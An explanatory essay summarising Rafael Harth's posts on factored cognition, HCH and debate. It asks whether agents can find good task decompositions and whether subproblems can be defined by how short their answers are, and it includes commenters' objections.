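Even if a task divides well, the agents may not discover how to divide it. Shah noted this in a summary of Rafael Harth's 2020–2021 series of posts on factored cognition. An idealised form of debate works only if the correct answer to every question has some tree of supporting claims whose final claims the judge can check. HCH also requires its members to find such a tree themselves.

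Harth's example is the proof that there are infinitely many primes. The key step is constructing a new prime from any finite list of primes. A skilled debater can present the claim that this is possible to the judge, who may be able to follow the argument for it. Someone in HCH who doesn't know the proof would have to think of asking whether such a construction exists.

Harth models this as a search through possible explanations. Suppose an answer has a million possible explanations, only one of which is simple enough to check. A person in HCH who has time to try 100 at random has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding it, while an ideal debater searches all of them. Tree decompositions of a known graph show a similar gap, since checking the width of a given decomposition is easy but finding one of minimum width is NP-hard.

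Arguably, HCH should just try more splits. Harth excludes such brute force, but Shah wasn't convinced that he should. Iterated amplification aims to approximate a tree of perhaps $2^{100}$ people (about $10^{30}$), and Shah doesn't expect the tree's reasoning to resemble an individual's.

Harth doubts HCH mainly because good questions usually come from the answers to earlier ones. In his simplest model, each answer increases a person's understanding by a fixed percentage. If that is 1%, then 100 questions multiply understanding by 2.7 and 1,000 multiply it by about 21,000. A person who thinks for years can go through millions of rounds of asking and answering, while someone in HCH has perhaps an hour. The person in HCH could ask a copy which question to ask next, but the copy would need a written message containing everything learned so far.

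Harth concluded that HCH probably wouldn't be superintelligent without brute force, but was more hopeful about debate, giving the idealised version about a 60% chance of working. Real debaters may fall short of the ideal. An honest debater has to identify the false step in an opponent's argument, and Harth thought early work on debate had shown this to be a serious difficulty.

### Subproblems with short answers

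Harth also suggested calling something a subproblem when its solution is short, counting only the information that matters for the whole problem. This definition requires no graph. A good decomposition hides as much complexity as possible. If someone thinks about a chess position for an hour, they make progress, but they can't easily summarise all of it for someone else. If they instead work out whether moving the bishop to e5 is a good idea, they may have a short answer to pass on, such as that the move is terrible.

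For example, three teams might each write 300,000 lines of a 900,000-line software project. If the parts fit together through simple interfaces, each team can ignore nearly everything inside the other two parts, so its job is only slightly harder than a separate 300,000-line project.

A small separator hides complexity in the same way. In the nine-edge colouring example, the agent for D needs only the number of ways to colour E, F and G, and a single number would still be enough if it covered a thousand vertices.

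However, Harth's definition is closer to communication across a cut than to treewidth. When the parity problem is written as a single constraint, every variable neighbours every other, but one bit can still summarise half of them. Harth would count that half as a good subproblem, although the constraint graph has no small separator.

Harth's definition also differs in measuring only the answer. The verdict on the bishop is short, but whoever works it out has to see the whole board. The same short question may also need an answer for many positions, just as agents without stored tables may have to answer the same question repeatedly. One commenter therefore suggested judging a decomposition by the total work it takes, including writing the questions and any repeated work.

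The commenter also offered a counterexample, in which the task is to compute two long strings and combine them bit by bit. Computing each string separately seems a natural way to divide the work, although both answers are long. Harth replied that it would be better for one helper to produce the first half of the combined result and another the second half, which halves the length of each answer. This divides the work by position instead of by string, as in the proofreaders' solution. Harth admitted that these subproblems might be harder to solve, depending on how the strings are computed.

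Harth's account adds an explanation of how a task can become easier to divide. He sees learning largely as finding ways to represent a subject so that each level hides the details below it. The helper variables in the parity problem do this on a small scale. Once someone has the idea of "even or odd so far", a problem of width 99 becomes one of width 2. If research works similarly, a question that no team can divide today might be easy to divide once someone invents the right concept.

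The drawback is that nobody can measure the length of an answer before knowing it. Another commenter objected that a company never knows in advance how many lines of code a project will take, and that a team building an Android app would lose out by ignoring the iPhone team's design work. Harth agreed that people often can't divide a topic well until they have thought about it a lot, and he suspected that finding the division may be most of the work.
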